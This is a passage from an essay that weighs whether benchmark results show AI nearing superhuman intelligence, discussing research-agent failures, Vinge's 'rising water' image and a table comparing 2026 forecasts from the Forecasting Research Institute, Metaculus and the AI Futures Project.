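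Systems with results like these still fail at work that a good researcher can do. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Help Net Security reported in September that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed successfully. Two case studies are a small sample, and models have improved since. But OpenAI's figure comes from ordinary work at a leading company and counts only successful tasks.

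### Why test scores do not settle it

A test needs questions that somebody can grade, so its designers leave out much of what makes research hard. A FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, and the person who set it has already decided that it is worth solving. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to judge whether they had found anything worth reporting. A machine may be superhuman at solving set problems but mediocre at judging its own findings.

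According to a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, early AI researchers believed that anyone who worked out the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human thought. Deep Blue proved them wrong. Today's models are much more general than a chess program, but the researchers' mistake is still a reason to ask what else a machine can do before taking a record score as evidence of superhuman intelligence.

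In 2010 Vinge set a very high standard when he spoke of creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". By that definition, a single lasting weakness would mean the forecast had not come true. That is too strict to be useful, because a machine that outdid everybody at science, engineering and politics could end the human era even if it were bad at humor.

In 2008 Vinge had used a better image, borrowed from Hanson, in which the tasks that only people can do are land and the growing abilities of machines are rising water. The land was once a continent, but by the end of the twentieth century it had become an archipelago. Vinge asked whether any of the islands were safe. FrontierMath Tier 4 was one of them, and it was submerged in fourteen months. But counting islands is not enough, because they differ in size. Choosing which problems to work on may be a single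 island, yet most research may depend on it.

### Current forecasts

Forecasters in 2026 disagreed by decades, partly because they were forecasting different things. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June, reports a survey from April and May. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records on shorter-range questions. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, has separate questions for "weakly general" and fully general AI, and the forecasts cited here are from July. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, is best known for its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*.

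| Forecast | What has to happen | Date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI does better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | Median, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 | The same |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes several tests, including a Turing test and an old video game | August 2028 | Developers must announce it publicly |
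| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes harder tests and can also assemble a model car | October 2032 | Developers must announce it publicly |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | AI does the best engineers' coding work, faster and more cheaply | 2027 | One scenario, not a median |

Someone could believe nearly all of these forecasts at once, because their definitions differ. A program might write code better than any engineer in 2027, pass Metaculus's easier tests in 2028 and still be worse than a good lawyer or editor in 2045. But the definitions probably don't explain the whole gap, and the conditions make it look smaller than it is. The institute's experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Their median date assumes that this will happen, and without that assumption it would be later than 2050.

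The AI Futures Project updates its estimates every few months, so the date in its scenario is a poor guide to its current opinion. In April 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. This trend is a better basis for a forecast than Vinge had, because it tracks what machines can do and not only how fast they run. But the forecast still relies on extrapolation, and it fails if the longest tasks need an ability that the shorter ones don't.

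None of the dates in the table is for superhuman intelligence itself. Outperforming nine in ten professionals is a lower standard than clearly exceeding the best human minds, though having to do so in every occupation makes it harder to meet. If the institute's experts are right about even the lower standard, Vinge's range will probably end about twenty years too early. Metaculus's forecasters expect general AI less than two years after his range ends, but their definition requires a robot, which a superhuman mind might not need.

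Simon and Good overestimated progress, but the panel's recent errors have been in the other direction. In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is only a moderate reason to think 2050 may be too late, because experts who underestimate how soon machines will pass tests could still be right about how long machines will take to outdo people at every job.
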